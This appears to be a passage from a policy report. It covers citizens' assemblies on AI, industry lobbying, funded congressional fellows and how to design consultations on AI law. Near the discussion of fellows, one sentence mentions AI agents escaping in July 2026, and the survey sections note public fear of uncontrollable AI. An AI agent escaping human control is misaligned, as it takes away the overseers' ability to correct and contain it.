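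The organisers had to adjust the draw because volunteers are not typical. Among the volunteers, 49.2% had a university-level education, compared with 44.0% of everyone who answered the questionnaire. The share in the final group was 37.5%. But no quota can correct for interest in the subject. Only about one in ten people answered the letter, and the organisers suspect that the technical topic put some of them off.

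On the first day, participants got to know one another, agreed rules for their discussions, heard an introductory talk on AI and met two members of the national parliament. On the second day, they questioned speakers, discussed in small groups which issues mattered most, and voted, which left eight clusters of issues. On the third day, they cut these to five and set objectives for each. On the last day, they drafted proposals, settled disagreements by vote and watched the editing on a large screen, so that the final wording was their own.

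### Who briefs the citizens

Experts influence an assembly through the opening briefing, which sets out what the subject includes, and through the speakers chosen to answer participants' questions. The content of the briefing or the choice of speakers can tilt the result even if every statement is true. Participants who hear about jobs and deepfakes, but never about models that evade human control, are unlikely to propose a safeguard against losing control. If most of the speakers work for companies that sell AI, participants will probably learn more about its uses than its failures.

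In Switzerland, the organiser also supplied the main expert. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, gave the introductory talk, which covered Swiss AI projects and the resources AI development needs. He spoke again the next day. The participants later proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients.

This doesn't prove that he steered them. Before the assembly met, 57% of survey respondents already had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Participants also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But they could judge only what they had heard, and an outside lecturer would easily have removed the doubt.

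In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, where national ministers meet, its foreign ministry organised a panel of 60 people over three weekends and chose AI as the theme. It sent 16,200 letters and received 1,170 positive replies. The Belgian Presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) explains that the organisers avoided a formal opening presentation because it would have imposed a "framework" on the panel. Participants instead saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications, and speakers responded to the points they raised. The organisers also left out explanations of how AI works because they considered the citizens' expertise "social and human, not technological".

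The organisers gave participants no briefing, but Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, argue that they probably still shaped participants' ideas through the demonstrations and a list of books and films. The list mixed science fiction with books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, and Petit and Oleart note that trade unions and critical digital rights groups were absent. A Microsoft representative sat on the seven-member oversight committee.

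Most seriously, Petit and Oleart report that the organisers, worried by how critical of AI the participants had been at first, changed the selection of speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" this view. Participants' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 out of 5 before the panel to 3.8 after it, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers say these figures confirm that citizens' panels are transformative. Participants may well have changed their minds because they learned more, but the new speakers could also explain part of the shift, and the organisers describe no comparison group that heard different speakers.

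Petit and Oleart attended every session, but they could follow only the French-speaking working groups, and they openly criticise panels like this one. Their account of the speakers is still hard to dismiss, because they say the organisers gave the reason for the change.

### What the participants asked for

The British exercise was smaller and quicker. Connected by Data, a group that promotes public involvement in decisions about data, ran it during the week of the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its *People's Panel on AI* (2023) describes a plan to select 12 people at random through the Sortition Foundation, which specialises in such draws. Members attended sessions of the AI Fringe, a series of events around the summit, and watched recordings of the summit's closing plenary, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023). Davies (2023), in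 *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, sets out their recommendations and thanks 11 members by name.

| | Switzerland, 2025 | Belgium, 2024 | United Kingdom, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 60 | 12 planned, 11 named at the end |
| Length | Four days | Three weekends | One week |
| Result | 20 proposals | Nine key messages | Seven recommendations |
| Government | A federal AI office, and an independent body to audit ethical practice | Public experts as capable as industry's, and global agreements led by the EU | A global governing body, and a central role for citizens in UK decisions |
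| Work | A levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and help with changing careers | AI that helps workers without replacing them, and continuous training | Training, possibly paid for by employers |
| Information and creative work | A label for human-made work, and a right for authors to refuse AI use of it | Treatment of deepfakes as high risk, and payment for authors | Openness from everyone involved, for example through a "flight recorder" for AI models |

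All three groups also wanted citizens to stay involved. The British panel asked the authorities to keep it going, the Belgians expected a follow-up, and the Swiss suggested further assemblies to check how the government carries out its AI strategy. People who have just spent several days in an assembly are not neutral on this point.

Petit and Oleart argue that the Belgian panel mainly built support for existing EU policy, which they think reflects the interests of large technology companies. The panel did call for more investment in European AI, but it also described monopolies as a possible danger to democracy and suggested exploring a universal basic income. They also say the panel's proposals gave little attention to ethical, social and environmental effects, yet one of its nine messages is about AI's environmental footprint and supports making polluters pay. The organisers may have influenced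 the panel's mood without controlling its conclusions.

In the spring of 2026 the University of Edinburgh held a fourth event that is easy to confuse with these, a one-day stakeholder assembly of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. Participants took part because of their role or interest in the subject. The organisers did not draw them by lot to mirror the population, so its results are much better evidence of what an informed network thinks than of what the public thinks.

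According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, the participants wanted long-term funding for AI skills and computing, a legal test of public benefit before companies could use Scottish health data, and clearer responsibility when AI contributes to a harmful clinical decision. The university's summary mentions no tests for dangerous capabilities. The report from the event recommends that the UK government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI.

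### What became of technical safety

Many of the Swiss respondents were worried about technical safety before anyone briefed them. In the survey, 81% were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, 63% about AI systems becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% about job losses. Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, and about 40% of them chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI (21.3% of all answers).

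Little of this reached the proposals. In their preamble, the participants called for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves and described AI as a "good servant, bad master". But they proposed no testing of models before release, no reporting of incidents and no specific safeguard against loss of control. The closest proposals were the body to audit ethical practice and a federal task force on cybercrime. Fewer people in the survey had worried about work, but it became one of the five main issues and received four proposals.

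The briefing may explain the difference. As the organisers describe it, Salathé's introduction covered the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects, but not dangerous capabilities or ways to test for them. A participant worried about such capabilities would have had to think of a safeguard without help from the briefing. Participants also chose the five issues themselves, and may have decided that other problems were more urgent.

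The Belgian panel's nine messages also contain no proposal on testing models for dangerous capabilities or on systems escaping human control. The panel did want the EU to be able to verify training data and humans to stay responsible for decisions in war. Its closest proposal to a safety sanction was that Europe must be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems that they misuse or that break European rules.

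Of the three groups, the British panel heard the most about catastrophic risk, because it was following a summit on AI safety. In reviewing the week, its members said they had wanted to hear more about "practical safety systems" to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. They also suggested that AI models should have something like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that companies could share what happened when something went wrong while protecting their intellectual property. This resembles the incident reporting rules that California and the EU later adopted, although nothing connects the panel to either. The panel did not specify what the recorder should store or who could demand to see it, so a lawmaker would still have needed technical advice to write the rule.

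These differences are what one would expect if participants ask for safeguards mainly when someone has told them about the danger. But the three exercises also differed in date and design, so they can't show that the briefing caused the differences.

### Looking for a trace in law

The Belgian panel met too late to influence the AI Act. EU negotiators agreed on the Act on 9 December 2023, a month before the ministry sent its invitations. The participants were surprised that the Act treated deepfakes as a low risk, and they asked for a change that officials could no longer easily make. In a text published by Press Club Brussels, the panel's promoters acknowledged "some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the Act on both deepfakes and the environment. The panel and the Act agree on the power to force AI systems off the market, but the Act already included that power, so the agreement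 is not evidence that lawmakers adopted the panel's idea.

According to Petit and Oleart, the organisers hoped to influence the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, a statement of political priorities. They had also suggested that the panel discuss how AI might develop instead of recommending what the EU should do, partly because technical advice could quickly become obsolete. This made the results harder to use, because an official can agree with a broad vision without changing anything.

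The government did not commission the British panel, so nobody in government had agreed to respond to it. Representatives of Google, the industry association techUK and other organisations responded at its final presentation. Two weeks later, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) reported one outside reference to the panel, in an account of an event on climate change, and asked readers for others. By February 2024 the follow-up consisted of a policy brief and public talks, judging by *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024).

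The Swiss report came out in February 2026. The organisers call it a "compass" for policymakers in EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, and they say in the report itself that they will explore ways to feed the proposals into future debates. They mention no authority that has promised to reply. Some proposals, such as a new federal office, are specific enough to look for in later Swiss bills.

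### Ireland's proposed assembly

An Irish assembly would start with a stronger connection to lawmakers. Parliament sets up the country's citizens' assemblies by resolution, and they then work independently of the government, as Taoiseach (prime minister) Micheál Martin explained in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025).

The parliament's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence first recommended an assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology in December 2025. The proposal was one of 85 recommendations in the committee's first interim report, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reported that the committee had held hearings in five different months that year. To address safety, the committee also asked for a national register of AI risks and compulsory impact assessments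 for high-risk systems in public services.

The committee repeated its call for an assembly in a second interim report on 9 June 2026. Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, belongs to Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. In the party's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said the government must set one up, citing mainly jobs, public services and young people's worries.

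The government does not appear to have agreed. Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly on 3 November (The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026)). In October the Taoiseach had instead planned a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair (The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026)) and announced a forum on AI's effects in the workplace (The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026)). The committee is a group of ministers, and the forum has a much narrower subject than the assembly would have.

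Even if the government changes its mind, an assembly might have little influence on duties for AI developers. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) published Ireland's AI bill in June and described it as a technical measure that adds no obligations to those in the EU's AI Act. Irish citizens who wanted stricter tests for frontier models would mostly have to persuade EU institutions. They could more directly affect Irish decisions on schools, retraining and the use of AI in public services.

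### Do governments act on the advice?

Some of the best evidence that citizens' assemblies can matter comes from Ireland, on subjects other than AI. Voters there legalised same-sex marriage in 2015 and removed the constitutional ban on abortion in 2018, both times after an assembly had recommended change (the first assembly included politicians as well as citizens). These cases don't translate easily to AI. The Irish constitution requires a referendum for any amendment, so the public had the final say on a fairly simple question. An AI law consists of many technical provisions, and legislators can drop or weaken each one without asking voters.

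Ministers can also weaken a recommendation before voters see it. Ireland's assembly on gender equality recommended that the constitution oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government instead proposed that the state "strive" to support it, and voters rejected that wording in March 2024.

The government has taken a long time to answer other recommendations. The assembly on Dublin's local government delivered its report in December 2022, according to the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Written answer 16* (2023). A written answer published by the Oireachtas (2024) shows that departments were still drafting their detailed response in May 2024, 17 months later. The government had also promised an assembly on education but had not yet set it up. Marc Ó Cathasaigh's *Citizens’ Assembly on Education* records a Taoiseach telling parliament that many recommendations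 of past assemblies had become reality, but that neither the government nor parliament had to accept every one.

Critics argue that governments pick the recommendations that suit them. Petit and Oleart found evidence of this in the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds, where 150 citizens made 23 recommendations. When the Commission published its virtual worlds policy that July, it acknowledged the panel but largely kept the citizens' proposals separate from its own, using them only on specific points or to support its arguments. In a better-known case, French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention "without filter", then rejected three of them outright in 2020.

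This objection is strong, but it applies to every channel that only advises. The White House also chose freely among the comments on its AI Action Plan. An assembly at least publishes agreed recommendations in advance, so outsiders can see which ones a government has dropped. They could not do that with the discussions at the US Senate's closed forums.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whose work Petit and Oleart discuss, worries that if a government followed an assembly automatically, everyone else would have to defer blindly to a few people chosen by lot. That would be a good reason not to let an assembly write AI law by itself, but none of the AI exercises had anything close to that power.

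### Can lay people judge technical risk?

The virtual worlds panel gives some support to people who doubt that citizens can handle such subjects. While the groups were finalising their recommendations in the third session, one participant asked for a definition of the metaverse, which was central to the subject. But the organisers had done little to help. In the first session, experts answered participants' questions only at the end of the last day, and alternated with an improvisational theatre group that gave comic answers to the same questions. The failure may reflect that briefing more than the participants' abilities.

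The Belgian participants wrote that they had not reached a fully developed view on AI and the economy, and proposed a separate panel on it. They also asked governments to employ neutral, independent experts on a par with industry's, while leaving the final decision to elected officials.

That division of work also makes sense for technical safety. Specialists have to test how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, because sixty people chosen by lot cannot establish that. But specialists have no special authority on how much risk the public should accept, or on whether developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it. Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng disagreed about that burden of proof at the Senate's forum on risk, and more test results alone would not have settled their disagreement.

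The Belgian request on deepfakes shows that the two kinds of question can be hard to separate. The participants were well placed to say that deepfakes threatened people's trust in what they see. Whether the AI Act's high-risk category would help is a legal and technical question, because people who make illegal deepfakes may ignore the duties that come with it. The panel partly addressed that risk by also asking for prompt penalties and more resources for the police.

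Lay people have not yet had a fair chance to judge frontier AI safety. As far as the published programmes show, none of these exercises had citizens chosen by lot hear from both people who test frontier models and people who doubt the danger, and then say what a developer should have to prove before releasing a model.

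## Lobbying, funded experts and other routes around the consultation

An organisation that loses an argument in a forum, a docket or a drafting group can still press it by meeting lawmakers privately, hiring their former aides, funding research that they will read or helping to pay for staff in their offices. The consultation's record shows none of this, so people who rely on it may credit a public comment with a change that a lobbyist had already secured in private meetings, or accuse officials of ignoring a group whose arguments reached them by another route.

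The public record can also be wrong about what an organisation wants. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The figure comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), for which the watchdog group POGO reviewed official filings. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

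Older technology companies spend more on lobbying, but they lobby on many subjects. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025) gives a only slightly lower figure of $5.8 million for a year earlier, and notes that such companies also lobby on privacy, digital taxes and content moderation. The rapid growth is therefore among companies that specialise in AI and its chips.

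Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record. Federal lobbying reports give one total per client, not broken down by subject, so any estimate depends on how the analyst treats reports that list AI alongside other issues. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, but not all of them work on AI.

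Lobbying reports list subjects and institutions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $2 million lobbying on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and its lobbyists met members of both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)). A company could list "AI safety standards" whether it wanted stricter or weaker ones. Some entries are vaguer. Bloomberg Government found that one firm described its work for Nvidia as concerning international trade in the semiconductor industry. The reports omit meeting dates, lawmakers' names and the wording the client wanted, which an investigator needs to trace a request into a bill.

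Trade associations report their lobbying separately, so a company's own total understates the lobbying done on its behalf. Together, 11 technology companies and their associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

Lobbying reports do not include election spending. AI companies, their executives and their investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of these groups do not disclose their donors. Such spending can affect who sits in Congress before any consultation opens, but it is hard to connect to a particular clause in a law.

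The donors also disagree with one another. POGO reports that some companies favour more oversight, and OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen a safety law it had once opposed. So Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

### Lobbying in Brussels

The European Union publishes more about who meets whom. Google and its subsidiaries had 302 meetings with EU decision-makers after the 2024 European election, Apple had 257 and Amazon 239, according to a Financial Times count reported in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026). Each had more meetings than any single European company, which *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) also notes.

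The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, 2025). Companies reported 378 meetings between January and June 2025, 146 with the Commission and the rest with members of the European Parliament. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* says that AI regulation and the Code of Practice were often on the agenda. The experts were revising the code during those months, so developers could make their case to politicians and officials in meetings, as well as through written comments and the providers' workshops.

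A newer study by the same two groups puts lobbying spending by large technology companies at €73 million in 2026. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier €151 million. Daniel Freund's *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026), a summary by a member of the European Parliament, explains that the new study covers only organisations spending more than €1 million a year, whereas the €151 million covers the whole digital industry.

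Both figures are probably too low. Companies report their spending to the EU register in bands, and the 2025 study used the lowest value of nearly every band, according to the summary *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*. Agence Europe reports that the campaigners also call the 2026 study's total for all industries an underestimate. A register entry for a meeting about "AI regulation" also doesn't show which words the company wanted changed.

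### What policy experts said in 2024

Because so little can be learned from filings, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who work on AI policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the Senate's roadmap, the EU code or SB 53 existed. The interviewees were mostly in the United States and included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked at a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels of industry influence and asked which mattered most.

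Agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems and solutions that officials consider, came up in fifteen interviews. Companies did this by warning that regulation would mean losing an "AI arms race" with China, running workshops on which risks matter, and promoting their own safety policies as a model for regulators. Advocacy, from private meetings to social dinners, came up in thirteen interviews. One interviewee had attended dinners that stretched the limits on gifts "to their broadest definition". Influence on academic research came up in ten interviews, and the selective release of information about AI systems in nine.

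Only one interviewee raised the possibility that companies swamp officials with information. That fits Tran and colleagues' finding that the volume of technical material in public comments probably does not lead to agency capture. Influence before a draft exists seems to matter more. An interviewee at a European think tank said this period is potentially the most important because it determines what the law looks like, and Yackee makes the same argument about American rules.

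These numbers show how many interviews each channel came up in, not how much it changed policy, and the sample was neither random nor large. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about its influence. The majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of those doubted that this applied to AI at the time. This gives little support to Andrew Ng's claim at the Senate forum that large companies were exaggerating danger to obtain rules against their rivals. However, a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to codify what they already do, so that competitors have to match it.

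Wei and colleagues incorrectly describe Microsoft as the only company with two representatives at the first AI Insight Forum. The roadmap's official list shows second representatives from other companies too, including Meta and Google. The claim accompanies an example about hiring, in which an interviewee recalled that a senior aide to Chuck Schumer had moved to Microsoft. The aide's move may have given Microsoft useful contacts, but the guest list is not evidence that it did.

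### Why news stories cannot give a rate of capture

*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) tries to map the whole range of influence. It lists 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and private meetings to "hyping technologies", and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles. Only 11 of the articles contained no mechanism, but this alone doesn't show that capture is nearly everywhere.

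The researchers drew 25 of the 100 articles from a collection that experts had shared with one another because the stories concerned influence over AI regulation. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, or about 10 and 2 articles, for a total of 12. If the researchers had instead used 75 articles from the experts' collection and 25 from Reuters, the same percentages would have given a total of about 31, with no difference in how companies behaved.

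Even a random sample of news articles would not show the rate of capture, which is the share of all laws or decisions that industry bent against the public interest. Reporters write about disputes and scandals more than routine meetings, and they can't report a private conversation that nobody tells them about. Several articles may cover one event, while an important change to a bill may get no coverage.

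Applying the list also takes much judgment. Two researchers read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. Their choices shared at least one mechanism for another 44 and none for 35. They then discussed the evidence and agreed on final labels, which removes simple mistakes but does not show that another team would reach the same result.

Many of the mechanisms also do not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. A company that ignores copyright law or exaggerates what its product can do may be doing harm without changing any regulation. Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results cannot show whether a mechanism affected a policy. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, a judgment that has to rest on other evidence. Their list is more useful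 as a guide to where investigators might look for capture.

### Funded researchers and congressional fellows

Companies can also influence lawmakers through experts who appear independent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that five of the 17 researchers who wrote a 2024 policy paper had business affiliations that the paper did not disclose. The businesses included World Labs, co-founded by Fei-Fei Li, and Together AI, co-founded by Percy Liang. Li, Liang and the policy paper's first author, Rishi Bommasani, also worked on California's expert report.

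These ties do not show that money changed anyone's advice. Casper and colleagues report that the large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for a large technology company or received money from one. A government that excluded them all would have few specialists left. Disclosure is more practical, because a reader who knows about a tie can check whether the advice favours the company.

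Outside money also pays for some people inside government. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that certain government posts have no public funding or depend on third parties to pay for them. Wei and colleagues also cite a 2023 Politico report that Google and Microsoft were helping to fund congressional staff working on AI. Such staff may bring knowledge that an office badly needs, but they may also change what it is willing to propose. A former staffer said that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to pursue "the most extreme" forms of regulation.

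Critics have made a similar charge against people who worry about catastrophic risk. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money went through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The critics argued that this network steered lawmakers towards speculative future disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination, and that AI companies would benefit from the delay in addressing them. Deepak P. (2024) made a broader complaint in *AI Safety*, writing that the safety debate had already pushed some regulation in undesirable directions and could give harmful AI "a veneer of safety".

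The foundation and Horizon replied that the funder did not direct the fellows' work, and that Horizon selected people for their skills, not for a belief in catastrophe. Defenders of such fellowships add that Congress has few technical staff, that the host offices decide what fellows do, and that outside organisations have for decades paid for scientists to work in Congress.

The reply addresses the suggestion that the foundation gave orders, but a funder can have influence without giving any. People who apply for a fellowship on emerging technology may already share its funder's concerns, and a fellow who knows most about one risk will probably talk about it most. Knowing who paid a fellow, however, is not enough to show that the fellow changed a bill. An investigator would need a draft from before the fellow arrived, or a comparison with similar offices that had no fellow.

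The Senate's record only modestly supports the critics. One of the nine forums dealt mainly with long-term risk, and the roadmap that followed imposed no safety duty on developers. If funded fellows drew more attention to catastrophic risk, that attention did not lead to a law there. Ng and Stuart Russell would have disagreed about whether the subject deserved more attention. The escapes of AI agents in July 2026 caused no catastrophe, but they make it harder to call loss of control purely speculative.

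Philanthropic influence can distort the advice that lawmakers hear, though it isn't regulatory capture in the usual sense, because foundations are not the regulated industry. A fair investigator should ask the same questions about fellows paid by a foundation as about fellows paid by Microsoft.

### Safety research as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that technical safety work can steer lawmakers away from binding rules. Their main example is testing models for dangerous capabilities. Companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, but also describe the science of testing as too young to write into law. Governments then fund research to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary promises look more credible and legislation less urgent.

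Some of the evidence comes from public consultations. Responding to a 2023 request for comment, OpenAI called the testing of AI risks "nascent" and urged the government to help develop it. In a 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the field's youth "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A test can protect the public and also help a company argue against a law, and Yew and Judge do not say that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere.

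The White House's AI Action Plan and SB 53 fit their account, since both address testing but neither requires developers to meet a standard. But testing is also hard to legislate because the science is young, and a law that prescribed the tests of 2023 in detail would be out of date by now.

People who want binding safety duties can accept most of this criticism. Because the science is young, Russell and Yoshua Bengio would put the burden on the developer, who would have to find an adequate test or keep the model off the market. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is more moderate. It requires state-of-the-art methods, so the tests can change without a new statute.

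The fight over SB 1047 also shows that companies treat compulsory tests differently from voluntary ones. The AI Now Institute, which often criticises the industry's account of safety, notes that large parts of the technology industry opposed the bill even though it covered only a narrow class of advanced models. If all talk of safety served the companies, they would have had little reason to oppose the bill. But Yew and Judge would also predict this opposition, because the bill would have turned promises into duties. The two sides differ mainly in emphasis. Yew and Judge want regulators to look at business incentives as well as technical measures, because a legal duty built around tests that companies design could still miss what matters.

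A mathematical model gives another reason to put duties on developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a game in which one company builds a general-purpose system and another adapts it for a particular use. Weak safety rules that apply only to the second company can make the final product less safe than no rules would. Suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance. The result is relevant to Ng's proposal to regulate applications instead of models. However, it depends on the game's assumptions, including strict penalties for breaking the rules, and has not been tested here against a real AI law.

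### Checking for private contacts

Before crediting or blaming a consultation, an investigator should search for private contacts and put them on the same timeline as the drafts.

| Contact | Where to look | How it affects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings before the first draft | EU meeting records, officials' diaries, US lobbying reports for that quarter | Clauses in the first draft may come from these meetings |
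| Meetings after the last public draft | The same records, and participants' accounts | A late change may have nothing to do with public comments |
| Position papers and suggested wording | Information requests, leaks, other governments that received the same paper | Distinctive wording that reappears in the law is much stronger evidence than a meeting |
| Former officials and funded staff | Employment histories, lists of fellows, funders' grant records | They show who had access, but the investigator still needs a matching request |
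| Research funding and election spending | Disclosures in papers, campaign finance records | A reason to look further, rarely evidence about one clause |

Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) combine such records in *By Invitation Only*, a study of EU laws on corporate sustainability. They compared a consultation held largely behind closed doors with leading legislators' meetings and companies' lobbying positions, and found that large companies and those with American links were over-represented. They also warn that the Commission's planned rules for consultations set no transparency or balance requirements for targeted meetings. If the Commission adopts those rules, future consultations on AI may leave fewer records to check.

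Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares companies' positions article by article with the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 Commission proposal that would reopen the AI Act. The Business and Human Rights Centre sensibly invited companies and trade associations to respond, since a company may be able to show that officials had the idea first.

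A consultation deserves credit for a later change to the text when the change matches a request first made there and a search finds no earlier private request for it. Private lobbying is the better explanation when a matching request reached officials before the consultation opened. When an organisation used both routes at about the same time, it may be impossible to tell from the evidence which one led to the change. The search for private requests should cover safety groups and their funders as well as companies.

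If nobody had to record contact with lobbyists, a lack of records is weak evidence that there was none. The US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so investigators often can't determine whether lobbying changed a federal bill. State records can be more useful. California's lobbying reports name the bills that each client lobbied on, so an investigator could identify the companies that lobbied on SB 53 in the summer of 2025, when contractors were dropped from the bill's whistleblower protections. To show that one of those companies obtained the change, the investigator would still need a letter or draft amendment asking for it.

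## Designing a consultation that keeps technical safety advice

A government planning a consultation on AI law has to decide when to hold it, whom to invite, what to ask, what to disclose, how to read the answers and how to respond. Useful evidence exists on timing, reading the answers and responding to them, but advice on conflicts of interest, payment and confidential sessions rests mostly on judgement.

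| Decision | Suggested choice | Sign of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to consult | Once before drafting and again on a draft | The final text appears days after comments close | Evidence for early influence, judgement on the number of weeks |
| Whom to invite | People with each kind of knowledge the law needs | Nobody in the room has run the tests under discussion | Some evidence for mixing groups, judgement on payment |
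| What to ask | A few questions about numbered clauses, plus one open question | Long answers that name no provision | Some evidence |
| What to disclose | Interests, attendance and requests for changes | A clause changes and no public document asks for the change | Judgement, informed by the EU code |
| How to read | Software sorts, people check, and a specialist reads the rare points | A summary with topics but no deadlines or thresholds | Evidence from tests of the tools |
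| How to respond | A decision and a reason for every distinct request | Replies such as "noted" | Evidence from US rulemaking |

### When to consult and whom to invite

Consulting before there is a draft lets outsiders raise dangers that officials have not considered, while consulting on a draft gives specialists exact wording to correct. Doing both takes longer and requires more work from unpaid participants, but Yackee's work on early lobbying suggests that companies will talk to officials before the draft anyway.

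Officials also need time to act on what they hear. Colombia's ministry had little, since it finished its roadmap six days after comments closed. In October 2025, Canada's industry department, ISED, gave the public 30 days to comment on a new AI strategy. Scassa argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that such short deadlines favour people with time and resources. The department also expected its expert task force to report within about a month, but did not publish the experts' reports until February. It did not extend the public's deadline. Some civil society groups boycotted the process and set up their own. Six weeks for comments on a draft and four for revising it seem reasonable minimums, though no study has established those numbers.

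*DOCKET* offers some evidence about whom to invite, drawn from 42.3 million comments on US regulation. Its software classified 63% of industry's claims as mainly about economic costs and benefits, and 67% of law firms' claims as mainly legal. Labour unions raised safety most often, at 39%. "Safety" here means accidents and risks to workers, not loss of control of an AI system, but the pattern suggests that inviting only companies and lawyers will produce advice about costs and legal authority. Nearly one in ten comments from individuals was technical, so officials who read only organisations' submissions will miss some specialists.

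It therefore makes sense to list the expertise the law calls for before choosing whom to invite. A consultation on a testing duty needs people who have tested frontier models, including some who doubt the danger, and a regulator who would have to read the results. It also needs a small developer who can say what the duty would cost a company without a legal department.

The government should offer independent researchers, small charities and people harmed by AI systems a flat daily fee and expenses, whatever they recommend, because some of them have no employer to pay for their time. Paid advisers may try to please the government, but publishing the rate and fixing it before the work starts reduces that risk. Without payment, the main independent advisers will be those a university or foundation can support.

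### What to ask and what to disclose

Canada asked which frameworks, standards, regulations and norms would make AI products trustworthy. An open question like this can bring in unexpected ideas, but officials can hardly trace the answers into a law. A specialist can do more with a narrow question, such as "Which incidents would clause 4 miss, and what wording would include them?" But whoever writes narrow questions decides what is up for discussion, and Canadian civil society groups complained that the online survey was biased towards particular outcomes. An easy safeguard is to end with an open question about what officials forgot to ask.

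Everyone who advises on the text should declare their employment, shares, clients, research funding and job offers from the past three years, including money from foundations with a position on AI risk. The government should publish the declarations before the first meeting. Members with a direct financial interest in a clause should be allowed to explain it but not to draft it. This is better than excluding everyone with a tie to industry, which would remove most academic computer scientists.

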